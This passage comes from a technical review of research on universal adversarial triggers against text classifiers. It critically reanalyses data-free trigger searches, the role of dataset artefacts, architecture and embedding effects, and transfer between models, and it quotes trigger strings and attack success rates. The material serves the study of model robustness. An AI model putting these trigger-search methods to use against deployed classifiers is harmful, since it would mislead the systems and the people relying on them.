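|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | Real reviews | worthless endurance useless | 93.6 | 9.6 |
| Positive to negative | Impressions | useless endurance useless | 93.6 | 9.6 |
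| Negative to positive | Real reviews | kid-empowerment hickenlooper enjoyable | 80.3 | 7.9 |
| Negative to positive | Impressions | compassionately hickenlooper gaghan | 80.3 | 8.1 |

Singla and colleagues state that they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, using the same published list as Wallace and colleagues. But these triggers include "useless", "worthless" and "enjoyable", which are obvious sentiment words, so the filter either failed or did not apply to these results.

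This makes the headline figure of 9.6% much less impressive. It should be compared with the 8.6% that Arockiaraj and colleagues evidently reached without a filter, not the 29.1% that Wallace and colleagues reached with one. An attacker could also have thought of "useless" without any search.

The comparison between real reviews and impressions is still informative, since both searches returned sentiment words. "Hickenlooper" is the better example of a hidden weakness, because both searches found it even though it is a film director's surname and expresses no opinion. The model had apparently learned to associate the name with praise, and the search based on impressions recovered that association without using any real reviews.

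Singla and colleagues also tested the triggers on a classifier with ELMo embeddings, which had not been used in the search. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones. The result for the first trigger is weak evidence that the classifiers share a flaw, because any competent sentiment classifier should react to "useless". The result for the second is stronger evidence, although "compassionately" may also count as praise.

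On SNLI, Singla and colleagues generated one-word triggers from ESIM using real pairs, impressions of both sentences, or impressions of the hypothesis alone. The table gives ESIM's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three triggers they list for each case.

| Correct label | No trigger | Real pairs | Impressions of both sentences | Impressions of hypotheses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 91 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
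| Neutral | 88 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Contradiction | 79 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 67.7 |

The source of the examples made almost no difference. Even without real data, contradictions were again by far the hardest to attack.

The entailment row is a poor test of a search method, however, because so many words work. Arockiaraj and colleagues picked a few words by hand for the same task, which an attacker could do without data or a model. "Except" cut a model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 91.0% to 5.1%, and "spaghetti" cut it to 19.6%.

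The neutral pairs are a harder test. Arockiaraj and colleagues' hand-picked "except" left accuracy on neutral pairs at 41.2%, and "because" raised it from 88.1% to 95.7%. These figures come from a separate experiment, but they suggest that lowering accuracy to about 13% takes more than an out-of-place word. Impressions led to words that did this, which is the best evidence from SNLI that the search can work without data.

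When the search used both sentences, it returned "nobody" and "no", negations that may not cause real errors. The hypothesis-only search also avoids this problem, because it returned "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", none of which negates the hypothesis. Each of these left accuracy on entailed pairs below 1%.

At least for entailed pairs, the hypothesis-only result is weaker evidence than Singla and colleagues suggest, because almost any reasonable search would have succeeded on those pairs. They see the result as further proof that SNLI is biased and that models use the biases.

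They also report that the triggers transfer "remarkably well" to the Decomposable Attention model. Most did, but "orangutan", which reduced ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs to 12%, lowered the other model's only from 80% to 75%. "Whatsoever", found by the search on real pairs, also transferred poorly, leaving 43% of entailed pairs correctly classified. An attack built on one model can evidently exploit quirks that another model lacks, whether or not the search uses real data.

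For paraphrase detection, Singla and colleagues attacked ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on MRPC. They write that the triggers reduced accuracy on both classes by more than 70%, but their table shows much smaller effects. The trigger "insisting sacrificing either" lowered accuracy on paraphrases from 95% to 45%, and "waistband interests stomped" lowered it on non-paraphrases from 80.9% to 61.6%. These are drops of 50 and 19 percentage points, or 53% and 24% of the starting accuracy.

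The MRPC results include no comparison with real examples or random words. If the trigger goes into only one of the two sentences, it also makes them less alike, so a model could reasonably stop classifying them as paraphrases. The effect on non-paraphrases, though smaller, may therefore be clearer evidence of error. The results show that the method has some effect on a pretrained model, but not that it matches a search that uses data.

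### What the impressions contain

To find out why impressions can replace real examples, Singla and colleagues measured how much each word in them reveals about the label. They used entropy:

H(Y | word) = −Σ p(k | word) × log₂ p(k | word),

where the sum runs over the classes k. With two classes, a word that occurs equally often in both has an entropy of 1 bit. If 95% of its occurrences are in one class, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits, and if all of them are, it is zero. Low entropy therefore means that the word nearly gives the label away.

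On all three datasets, the words in the impressions had lower average entropy than 350 words drawn at random from the vocabulary. A word that occurs only once always has zero entropy, but this affects the random words too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Entropy does not show which class a word is associated with, so Singla and colleagues also computed each word's PMI with the class of its impression, using add-10 smoothing. The table gives the average percentile and some of the highest-ranked words.

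| Dataset and class | Average PMI percentile | High-ranking words |
|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 73.9 | beautifully, wonderful |
| SST, negative | 78.0 | dull, worst |
| SNLI, contradiction | 67.9 | naked, sleeping, tv |
| SNLI, entailment | 70.9 | human, athletic |
| SNLI, neutral | 69.0 | about, treasure |
| MRPC, paraphrase | 77.2 | experts, such |
| MRPC, non-paraphrase | 81.9 | biological, important |

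Singla and colleagues describe these percentiles as very high, which is true of the listed words, all of which rank above the 99th percentile. But the overall averages are 68 to 82, and words drawn at random from the vocabulary would average about 50, so the impressions mix strong artefacts with many ordinary words. All ten of Wallace and colleagues' triggers for contradiction were above the 95th percentile. Their search seems to concentrate on artefacts much more than Singla and colleagues' search does.

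Singla and colleagues found "naked", "sleeping" and "tv" in texts generated from the model alone, which is still striking because earlier researchers had picked out these words by studying the dataset.

They then tested whether words from the impressions could serve as triggers without a second search. They took the first word of each impression, picked those that worked best on impressions of another class, and put them in front of real hypotheses from that class.

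| Impression the words came from | Correct label of the real pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 91% | ballet 5%, nap 2%, olives 9% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 88% | nap 14%, hubble 21%, snakes 9% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 91% | championship 0.1%, semifinals 0.9%, aunts 0.5% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 79% | disoriented 69%, arousing 67%, championship 65% |
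| Entailment | Neutral | 88% | beatboxing 77%, insects 68%, reclining 83% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 79% | qualities 70%, coexist 71%, stressful 70% |

Words from contradiction impressions are very effective on the other two classes, while words from entailment impressions are weak on both. Singla and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which entailment words lowered accuracy on contradictions from 91% to less than 10% and contradiction words had no appreciable effect on any other class.

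The description must be the wrong way round. ESIM started with 91% accuracy on entailed pairs but only 79% on contradictions, so a fall from 91% must be on entailed pairs. The table as arranged here also agrees with the other evidence from SNLI, in which added words readily produce contradiction or neutral but hardly ever entailment.

Singla and colleagues argue from the experiment that a class with fewer artefacts is harder to attack, and suggest that dataset designers could use this to make models more robust. With the directions corrected, however, contradiction is both the class whose words do the most damage to other classes and the class that is hardest to attack. This fits Verma and Agarwal's suggestion that strong giveaway words protect the examples that contain them. Reducing the artefacts in a class might therefore protect the other classes but make that class easier to attack.

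The three SNLI classes differ in average PMI by only three percentile points, far too little to explain why accuracy falls to nearly zero on one class and stays above 60% on another.

### What "data-free" means

All three papers use the term "data-free", but their attackers start with different things.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What else the experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Mopuri and colleagues | An image classifier's architecture and weights | No photos until the final evaluation |
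| Li and colleagues | A text classifier and one example outside the target class | A test-set example, a vocabulary from the training data and a list of sentiment words |
| Singla and colleagues | A text classifier, including its embeddings | The classifier's vocabulary and, for SST, a list of sentiment words |

For Li and colleagues, the term describes what an attacker could do more than what they did in their experiments. Their abstract refers to "one arbitrary example which could be manually crafted", which seems feasible because the example only has to belong to the right class. But in the experiments they used the first suitable example in the test data, so it had the length, style and vocabulary of the data they later used to evaluate the trigger. A made-up review might work just as well, but they don't report testing one.

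The vocabulary is a less obvious source of information. For the classifiers without BERT, Li and colleagues built the word list from the training data. One trigger word they list for AG News, "quickinfo", occurs 1,813 times in the target class and never in another. An attacker with only a general English dictionary would not have considered it.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because a word-level classifier needs a list matching words to embeddings in order to run, so anyone who obtains a working copy of the model normally gets the list too. Such an attack can reasonably be called data-free because the attacker needs no texts or labels, although the list still provides some information from the training data.

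Singla and colleagues claim their attack needs no knowledge of the type of data, the length of the samples or the vocabulary. The claim about vocabulary is too strong for the same reason. They also say they need access only to the embedding layer and the model's outputs, but computing the gradient at the embeddings means working backwards through every layer in between, so the attack is white-box in the ordinary sense.

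The paper's practical motivation therefore doesn't quite match its method. Its example is Google's language service, which returns sentiment scores while Google keeps the training data private. An attacker who sees only scores would have to rely on transfer from another model. The realistic target is a model whose owner has published the weights but not the data.

### One example or several hundred impressions

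Li and colleagues say briefly that class impressions make the trigger search converge faster but are not necessary. They cite their own experiments but give no figures, and neither paper compares the two methods on the same classifier.

Faster convergence would also apply only to the second search. The attacker first has to generate several hundred impressions, each with its own search. DFAG needs at most ten rounds with ten pseudo-samples each, so it probably needs much less computation overall. It is also simpler, as long as the attacker knows the task well enough to write a suitable example.

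The main advantage of impressions is variety. Because they contain different words, they can serve the second purpose of a dataset, which is to weed out triggers that work on only one text. This could matter on the Yelp CNN, where DFAG failed completely. Singla and colleagues did not test any CNNs, so impressions may be unnecessary for most models but useful for those on which a single example fails.

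Impressions may even work better than real texts for finding triggers. A positive impression for SST consists almost entirely of strong praise, and a trigger that can outweigh ten such words should easily flip an ordinary review. This would help explain why the search over 300 impressions did as well as the search over 900 real reviews. Singla and colleagues don't test this explanation, and impressions could also work worse if they were so unlike real texts that their triggers didn't work on real texts.

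### Where the weakness is stored

Attacks that succeed without data show that a copy of the model can be all an attacker needs. It was already clear that a trigger's effect on a given text depends only on the model. The experiments show that the attacker can also build a trigger without a sample of the texts, because either one example represents the others well enough or the model can supply substitutes.

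*Finding the Cheat Code*, a blog post by one of Singla's co-authors, goes further, claiming that the model has in effect memorised the shape of its own decision boundaries and that its parameters contain "choke points" where a short input can override everything else. The post attributes these to how training works in general. But the experiments behind it measure only how well triggers work. They do not locate the weakness in particular weights or compare training methods. The post also says the SST trigger would work on a restaurant review or a book recommendation, but Singla and colleagues tested it only on film reviews.

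Data-free attacks are compatible with the artefact explanation, because a weakness can come from the dataset and still be stored in the model's weights. If SNLI's crowd workers had not written "nobody" or "sleeping" in so many contradictions, a model trained on their sentences would have been less likely to associate those words with the label. Once the model has learned the association, deleting the dataset would not remove it. The high PMI of some impression words is also evidence for the artefact explanation.

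But the success of a data-free attack cannot by itself establish that explanation, because the same search would also find a weakness that came from pretrained embeddings, the architecture or chance events in training. Singla and colleagues conclude that an attacker can obtain triggers equally well from the dataset or from the model. The tests with words chosen by counting support this for SNLI, but not for SQuAD or the contract data.

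A failed attack without data is equally hard to interpret. The Yelp CNN had a trigger that worked on every review, and DFAG missed it with both kinds of pseudo-samples. A developer who tested that model with DFAG alone would have concluded that it was safe.

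## Whether models that rely less on artefacts resist better

If triggers exploit artefacts, classifiers that rely less on artefacts should be harder to attack. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that CNNs and LSTMs were more vulnerable to triggers than self-attention models. They suggest this is because CNNs and LSTMs base their predictions on artefacts, while self-attention models mostly do not.

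Lower attack success rates against self-attention models would not be enough to show that relying less on artefacts makes a model more resistant. These models would also have to rely less on artefacts, and that would have to be what protects them, rather than some other feature of their design.

### How the three designs compare

The classifiers were small. The CNN had six filters for each of four window widths, from two to five words, so it reduced every text to 24 numbers. The LSTM had two layers. The self-attention model had only one, compared with twelve in the standard version of BERT. That layer had five attention heads, which are separate sets of weights that work in parallel.

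Li and colleagues trained each design on SST-2, Yelp and AG News, using embeddings that were either learned from the task itself or pretrained with GloVe, FastText or BERT. They kept the pretrained embeddings fixed during training so that only the rest of the classifier could learn the dataset's artefacts.

The versions without pretrained embeddings give the cleanest comparison because they are trained only on the task's data. The table shows the success rate of the baseline attack, Wallace and colleagues' search over batches of real examples.

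| Dataset | LSTM | CNN | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 53% | 100% | 43% |
| Yelp | 55% | 100% | 15% |
| AG News | 30% | 100% | 2% |

Self-attention has the lowest rate on every dataset, but on SST-2 it is only 10 points better than the LSTM. The CNN is the clear outlier. In the paper's abstract, Li and colleagues group CNNs and LSTMs as the more vulnerable designs. In the abstract on the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language research, they single out CNNs as extremely vulnerable, which fits the table better.

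Other researchers have found CNNs just as easy to attack. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, added two words to film reviews and cut a CNN's accuracy to between 0.2% and 2.8%, depending on the dataset and target class.

A CNN's weakness to triggers may have little to do with artefacts. The CNN keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a trigger that produces a very strong response determines that filter's output, however long the review is. Any word that produces such a response would work, whether or not the response stems from people's writing habits. In a self-attention model, by contrast, the weights in each mixture add up to one, so the trigger shares the weight with every other word.

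A low success rate can also mean that the search missed a good trigger. This happened to the baseline on the Yelp LSTM, where DFAG reached 100%. DFAG also beat the baseline, by 38% to 10%, on an AG News self-attention model with FastText embeddings. Counting only the best attack on each classifier in the table widens the gap on Yelp between the LSTM, at 100%, and the self-attention model, which stays at 15%.

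Li and colleagues don't report the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered texts. Knowing it would help here, because a poorly trained model might respond weakly to every word, artefact or not.

### The trigger words and their counts

To test whether artefacts explain the difference, Li and colleagues looked up how often each trigger word occurs in the target class, and ranked the vocabulary by PMI with that class, where rank 1 is the highest. The table shows some of the words they list.

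| Dataset (vocabulary) | Word | Model | Occurrences in the class | PMI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (17,356) | appears | LSTM | 11 of 11 | 3,664 |
| | Lawrence | CNN | 11 of 12 | 4,747 |
| | unique | LSTM | 13 of 14 | 4,990 |
| | mess | Self-attention | 1 of 30 | 15,939 |
| | pleasurable | Self-attention | 0 of 4 | 17,181 |
| AG News (114,068) | hellip | LSTM, CNN | 80 of 80 | 13,187 |
| | quickinfo | LSTM | 1,813 of 1,813 | 13,250 |
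| | Spitzer | CNN | 220 of 238 | 16,114 |
| Yelp (746,663) | Slowest | CNN | 117 of 117 | 311,557 |
| | Horrible | LSTM | 4,136 of 4,158 | 311,571 |
| | giving | LSTM | 8,184 of 12,057 | 338,822 |
| | restrain | Self-attention | 8 of 41 | 735,421 |

The triggers for CNNs and LSTMs occur mostly, and often only, in the target class, while those for self-attention models seldom occur there. Li and colleagues list no self-attention triggers for AG News because none worked well.

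The most convincing artefacts come from AG News. "Hellip" is the HTML code for an ellipsis, and "quickinfo" also looks like leftover web formatting, so neither has anything to do with business. "Spitzer" is probably Eliot Spitzer, who was pursuing financial firms as New York's attorney general when the news items appeared. His name was a good predictor of business news in 2004, but would not be in a collection from another decade.

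The Yelp words are much weaker evidence. "Horrible", "inedible" and "Slowest" are real complaints, so their high counts reflect their meaning. "Horrible" may have got past the filter for sentiment words because it is capitalised.

### Problems with the counts

Two further problems appear when the figures in the table are compared with one another. Li and colleagues discuss neither of them.

The counts are a better guide than the PMI ranks, which are partly arbitrary because words that occur only in the target class all tie for the top score. All 12 occurrences of the SST-2 trigger "Feels" are in the target class, yet it ranks 3,665th, so at least 3,665 words, more than a fifth of the vocabulary, share the top score. "Quickinfo" is probably the word most indicative of its class in AG News, but thousands of words rank above it, presumably because many of them occur only once or twice.

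The other problem is that some of the SST-2 words do not fit the target class, which Li and colleagues give as "negative". If the counts are for negative reviews, "mess" would occur in one negative review and 29 positive ones, which is hard to believe. "Refreshingly", a trigger for the CNN, would occur ten times in negative reviews and never in positive ones.

The explanation is probably that the table mixes triggers for both classes. "Unique" has 93% of its occurrences in the class and "Lawrence" has 92%, so "unique" should rank higher in any single list, but it ranks 243 places lower. If the table is mixed, "mess" would be a trigger for "positive" that occurs almost only in negative reviews, and "pleasurable" would be a trigger for "negative" that never occurs in negative reviews.

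This reading sharpens the contrast between the designs, because the self-attention triggers would directly contradict the word counts. But it also means that self-attention models have triggers that artefacts of this kind cannot explain. On SST-2, the baseline succeeded on 43% of reviews against the self-attention model without pretrained embeddings, so a model can apparently ignore single-word artefacts and still be fairly easy to attack.

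### Using the top five words as triggers

Word counts show only that triggers overlap with artefacts. Li and colleagues ran a more direct test by attacking each design with five SST words with the highest PMI. The success rates were as follows.

| PMI rank of the word | LSTM | CNN | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
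| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that only the self-attention model is robust to artefacts. They rightly chose the words from the data, but five words are very few. The choice of these five is also arbitrary, because thousands of words tie for the highest PMI. Li and colleagues write that they selected the five manually, but don't name them.

The rates are also low enough that most of the words may have had no effect. Success rates include mistakes the classifier would make anyway, and Wallace and colleagues' classifier got about 14% of positive SST reviews wrong without an attack. A rate of 0.1 or 0.2 could therefore be close to these models' ordinary error rates. Only the CNN's rates of 0.4 and 0.5 are clearly higher.

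The five success rates of zero are lower than the error rate one would expect from a small classifier, which suggests that the self-attention model rarely predicted "negative" even without an added word. A model that always answered "positive" would get the same five zeros. The success rates with no added word would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper does not report them.

### A stronger test with synonyms

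Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence, though from a different kind of attack. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, they attacked 63 classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. These attacks are input-specific, but the experiment includes a set of replacement rules derived from word counts alone. The rules favour synonyms that have a lower PMI with the correct label and a higher PMI with the others.

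For comparison, Yuan and colleagues made a second set of rules from the scores of six trained models. In one news item, these rules changed "keep" to "preserve" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush", and all 63 classifiers misclassified the altered item. Neither set of rules needs access to the model under attack. The table gives the percentage of texts on which each set succeeded when it could change up to 30% of the words.

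| Dataset | Source of the rules | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Word counts | 45.1 | 39.7 | 19.7 |
| AG News | Model scores | 75.9 | 75.1 | 33.0 |
| Film reviews | Word counts | 87.3 | 84.3 | 45.1 |
| Film reviews | Model scores | 95.3 | 89.1 | 58.3 |

BERT, a self-attention model, was about half as vulnerable to the count-based rules as the LSTM and the CNN. Because these rules replace words with synonyms, they come closer to isolating artefacts than a trigger like "Horrible" does. Not all the synonyms are neutral, though, and one rule for film reviews changes "average" to "mediocre".

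But BERT also resisted the model-based rules. On AG News, the count-based rules were about 60% as successful as the model-based ones against both the LSTM and BERT. If BERT were especially resistant to artefacts, that figure should have been lower for BERT. It was lower on film reviews, at 77% for BERT and 92% for the LSTM. The evidence that BERT is especially resistant to artefacts is therefore mixed. The comparison is also imperfect, because the trained models that supplied the model-based rules had probably learned artefacts too.

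### Whether context protects a model

Li and colleagues attribute the robustness of self-attention to its use of context. They argue that a model that processes each word in relation to all the others cannot use a single word as a shortcut for predicting the label.

The problem with this explanation is that context can make a model either more or less resistant to triggers. If every word's vector depends on every other word, a trigger can alter every vector in the review. An LSTM also uses context, since the summary it carries forward affects how it processes each new word.

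Yuan and colleagues found that BERT and its relatives spread their attention over more of a text's words, while other models concentrate on a few keywords. An attacker who changes only a few words would then have less influence on BERT.

An example from Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, illustrates the difference. Their LSTM, which had an attention layer on top, gave 53% of its attention to "enjoyed" in "I truly enjoyed my visit here". Replacing "my" with "cello" cut this to 31% and flipped the prediction to negative. BERT's attention hardly moved when they replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed", but its prediction flipped as well, so steady attention did not keep the answer steady. (BERT has a better excuse, because "enjoyed" was the only word that expressed an opinion.)

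Triggers may not work by capturing attention. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) expected trigger words to draw a disproportionate share of attention when DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified film reviews, but they found no conclusive evidence of this.

### Pretrained embeddings reverse the ranking

Li and colleagues' own results contain the strongest evidence against the idea that self-attention protects a model. The table gives the baseline's success rates on the LSTM and the self-attention model with each type of embedding.

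| Embeddings | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, self-attention | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, self-attention | AG News, LSTM | AG News, self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the task | 53% | 43% | 55% | 15% | 30% | 2% |
| GloVe | 43% | 100% | 81% | 97% | 30% | 0% |
| FastText | 85% | 100% | 58% | 98% | 20% | 10% |
| BERT | 43% | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With GloVe or FastText, self-attention was *more* vulnerable than the LSTM on both review datasets. On Yelp, replacing the learned embeddings with GloVe raised the attack's success rate from 15% to 97%, with the same design and training data. Averaged over the nine combinations without BERT, the attack succeeded on 52% of texts for self-attention and 51% for the LSTM.

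Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained embeddings can make self-attention models vulnerable. They call this counter-intuitive and treat it as a separate weakness in the embeddings. But if context prevented a model from relying on single words, it should do so whatever embeddings the model starts with.

The result doesn't rule out artefacts. GloVe gives related words similar vectors, so a classifier that learns to associate a few words with "negative" will extend the association to their neighbours, and the attacker can then choose the most extreme of them. A model that learns its embeddings from SST-2 alone extends such associations much less. If this explanation is right, the self-attention model without pretrained embeddings resisted triggers partly because it had learned less. The paper does not specify which embeddings the models in the artefact tests used, so it is unclear whether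 the self-attention models that failed on nearly every review would also have ignored the top five words.

BERT embeddings had the opposite effect. They lowered the attack's success rate against CNNs from 88–100% to 4–25%, even though a CNN with BERT embeddings still keeps only each filter's strongest response. BERT's self-attention layers may be responsible, and Li and colleagues warn that these layers interfere with the comparison of designs. But BERT is also extensively pretrained and splits words into tokens differently.

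### Transfer between embeddings

If a weakness comes from the embeddings, a trigger should transfer best to models that share them. Li and colleagues tested this with triggers computed on three LSTMs. Because some target models are hard to fool with any trigger, they divided the success rate of the transferred trigger by the success rate of a direct attack on the target:

normalised transfer = success of the transferred trigger / success of a direct attack.

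On Yelp, for example, the trigger from the FastText LSTM fooled the LSTM with BERT embeddings on 6% of reviews. A direct attack fooled it on 14%, so the normalised figure is 0.06 / 0.14, or about 0.43. (The paper gives 0.44, presumably because of rounding.) A figure of 1 means the transferred trigger works as well as one computed for the target. Each cell below gives the results for an LSTM, a CNN and a self-attention model, in that order.

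| Dataset and source LSTM | Targets with FastText | Targets with GloVe | Targets with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, FastText | 1, 0.80, 0.42 | 0.20, 0, 0.05 | 0.44, 0.08, 0 |
| Yelp, GloVe | 0.31, 0.07, 0 | 1, 0.31, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.08, 0 |
| Yelp, BERT | 0.08, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.37, 0.18, 0.15 | 1, 0.67, 0.70 |
| SST, FastText | 1, 1, 0.93 | 0.70, 0.91, 1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.12 |
| SST, GloVe | 0.96, 1, 0.82 | 1, 0.96, 1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.12 |
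| SST, BERT | 0, 0.10, 0.05 | 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 1.16, 1.56 |

On Yelp, the results support the claim that triggers transfer better between models with the same embeddings. The FastText trigger kept 80% of its effect on the FastText CNN and had no effect on the GloVe CNN. On SST, however, triggers transferred between FastText and GloVe models almost as well as between models with the same embeddings, and BERT was the only exception.

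The figure of 0.44 is less impressive than it looks, because dividing by a small number magnifies ordinary errors. The Yelp classifiers that Hsieh and colleagues trained were wrong on 6% to 13% of reviews without any attack, so a success rate of 6% may reflect no effect. In the table, the FastText and GloVe triggers had nearly identical results on every model with BERT embeddings, as one would expect if neither trigger had any effect and the figures recorded only the models' usual mistakes.

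The figures above 1 show that the direct attacks did not always find the best trigger. The trigger computed for the BERT-based LSTM worked 56% better on the BERT-based self-attention model than the trigger computed for the self-attention model itself. The low success rates for BERT-based models in the earlier table therefore understate how vulnerable those models are.

Triggers can also transfer between embeddings more easily than the Yelp results suggest. In *MINIMAL*, SST triggers transferred from word2vec, another set of static embeddings, to ELMo.

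### Why another study ranked architecture above embeddings

Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. They changed one feature of a model at a time and measured how much less often adversarial texts fooled the altered model. As a baseline, they trained two copies of each model that differed only in random starting weights, and measured transfer between the copies. The table gives the loss of transfer, in percentage points, relative to this baseline. PWWS and GA are methods of choosing synonyms.

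| What differs between the models | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into words, pieces of words or characters, mattered most in every column. Architecture came second and embeddings third. With GA, the last three hardly differ, so the ranking depends mainly on the PWWS results.

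Li and colleagues note the disagreement and point out that Yuan and colleagues studied input-specific attacks. This may partly explain the disagreement, since those attacks use synonyms that have to suit one text, while a trigger can be any word in the vocabulary. However, the two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

The largest and most consistent gaps in Li and colleagues' table are between BERT and the static embeddings. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so these comparisons also change the tokenisation, which Yuan and colleagues would expect to have a large effect. In their experiment, "embeddings" means a choice between random, GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors in a model that reads whole words. Li and colleagues' most similar comparison is between GloVe and FastText on SST, where they also found little loss of transfer.

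The remaining gap, between GloVe and FastText on Yelp, may have arisen because Li and colleagues froze the embeddings. Yuan and colleagues say they initialised their models with pretrained vectors, so training could probably adjust the vectors, and models that started with different ones could have become more alike. Yelp's vocabulary is also more than 40 times as large as SST-2's, so the search can draw on many more rare words, whose vectors may differ between collections.

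The studies also disagree about whether pretrained embeddings make a model weaker. Yuan and colleagues conclude that they make it more robust to transferred attacks, but the evidence for static embeddings is weak. On average, adversarial AG News items fooled 41.5% of models with random starting vectors, 41.3% with word2vec, 41.2% with FastText and 38.4% with GloVe. BERT gave the clearest gain, at 21.0%, and ELMo also gave clear gains in some comparisons.

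### Fine-tuned transformers

Researchers usually fine-tune BERT, meaning they adapt the whole model to a task instead of freezing it and training a small classifier on top. BERT and related models are transformers, named after the self-attention design they share.

Hsieh and colleagues compared such a model with an LSTM and a three-layer BERT that had no pretraining. This helps separate the effect of the design from that of pretraining. Each attack was input-specific and replaced one word in a Yelp review. They used 100 reviews that all the models had classified correctly, so ordinary errors could not inflate the success rates.

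| How the attack chooses the word and its replacement | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word, replaced with a synonym | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| The word with the most attention, replaced with any word | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| The word that most affects the prediction, replaced with any word | 79% | 52% | 53% |

Pretraining made almost no difference under the strongest attack, so the gap of about 26 points seems to come from the design. But it cut the success rate of the weaker attacks by about half.

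Some of that gap may come from changes in the reviews' meaning. Hsieh and colleagues also ran a version of the strongest attack that tried to preserve meaning, and it succeeded on 78% of reviews for the LSTM and 50% for BERT. Human raters recognised the original sentiment in only 52.1% of the altered reviews for the LSTM, compared with 68.8% for BERT. Multiplying each success rate by the matching recognition rate gives a rough estimate of real errors, 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT, which is a much smaller gap.

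Triggers can make a fine-tuned transformer fail almost completely. Subhash and colleagues used Wallace and colleagues' search to find triggers for DistilBERT. Five tokens reduced its accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and on negative ones from 92.4% to 10%. Ten tokens reduced both to below 2%. They mention no filter for sentiment words in describing the attack, so some of the triggers may have been plain insults or praise. Even so, if the model interpreted words in context, five tokens should not outweigh the rest of the text in almost every review.

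The dataset may matter as much as the model. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same type of search cut the accuracy of recurrent networks and CNNs to below 9% on four datasets, while BERT kept between 53% and 85% on three of them and fell to zero on SST. The comparison is rough because the models may have contained words planted for a defence. Le and colleagues say that SST has many more artefacts than the other three datasets, which would fit BERT's failure there, but they give no count.

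Triggers computed on older architectures also work on BERT. Song and colleagues computed triggers on an LSTM and used them against a BERT classifier that had correctly labelled over 91% of the SST reviews in each class. The triggers lowered its accuracy by between 14% and 51%. They also lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different collection of film reviews by between 18% and 34%, so at least some of the associations they exploit are not specific to SST.

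All these transformers belong to BERT's generation, and none of the studies compares the designs on a current language model. Li and colleagues say their result should be checked on larger models.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The existing comparisons cannot isolate the effect of artefacts, because BERT differs from an LSTM in design, pretraining and tokenisation, and nobody controlled how many artefacts the training data contained. To test whether reliance on artefacts makes a model vulnerable, an experimenter would have to set the strength of an artefact and measure its effect on otherwise similar models.

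To catch attackers, Le and colleagues added chosen words to training examples from one class and labelled the results as the other class, so that a search for triggers would tend to find the planted words or similar ones. The method worked on recurrent networks, CNNs and BERT, which suggests that self-attention does not stop a model from learning a single-word shortcut. But the planted words always determined the label regardless of the rest of the text, and few natural artefacts are that reliable.

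A fairer version would leave the labels unchanged. The experimenter could insert a neutral word such as "lamp" into 1,000 film reviews, of which 500, 700 or 900 are negative. A second word, inserted equally often into positive and negative reviews, would serve as a control. The experimenter would then train an LSTM, a CNN and a self-attention model on the same data with the same tokenisation, using each type of embedding and repeating the training several times with different starting weights. The models should be about equally accurate on unaltered reviews.

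Each model would then get two scores. The first, its reliance on the artefact, is how much more often it answers "negative" when "lamp" appears than when the control word appears. The second, its general vulnerability, is the success rate of the best trigger found in several searches that exclude both planted words and sentiment words.

If Li and colleagues are right, self-attention models will score low on both attack success and reliance on "lamp", whichever embeddings they use, and the two scores will rise together across all the models. If the CNN remained the easiest to attack even when it ignored "lamp", a better explanation would be that it keeps only the strongest responses. If GloVe made the search more successful without increasing reliance on "lamp", the weakness would seem to come from the embeddings.

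## Universal attacks that the task's own dataset does not explain

A dataset artefact can mislead only a model that learned from the dataset, so it can't explain why a trigger works on a model that never trained on a dataset for the task. How often words appear with each label also can't fully explain an attack that adds no words, such as a small change to the embeddings.

Researchers have reported both kinds of attack. Few of the cases completely rule out artefacts of the task's dataset as an explanation, because most of the classifiers had some training on the task, and the others' general training data may have included the benchmark. Still, these artefacts can explain less of an attack's success when the classifier had less training on the task.

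### One vector for every word

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT on four datasets and then looked for a single vector δ that does damage when added to the embedding of every token:

maximise over δ: the average of L(y, f(x + δ)) over many texts x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

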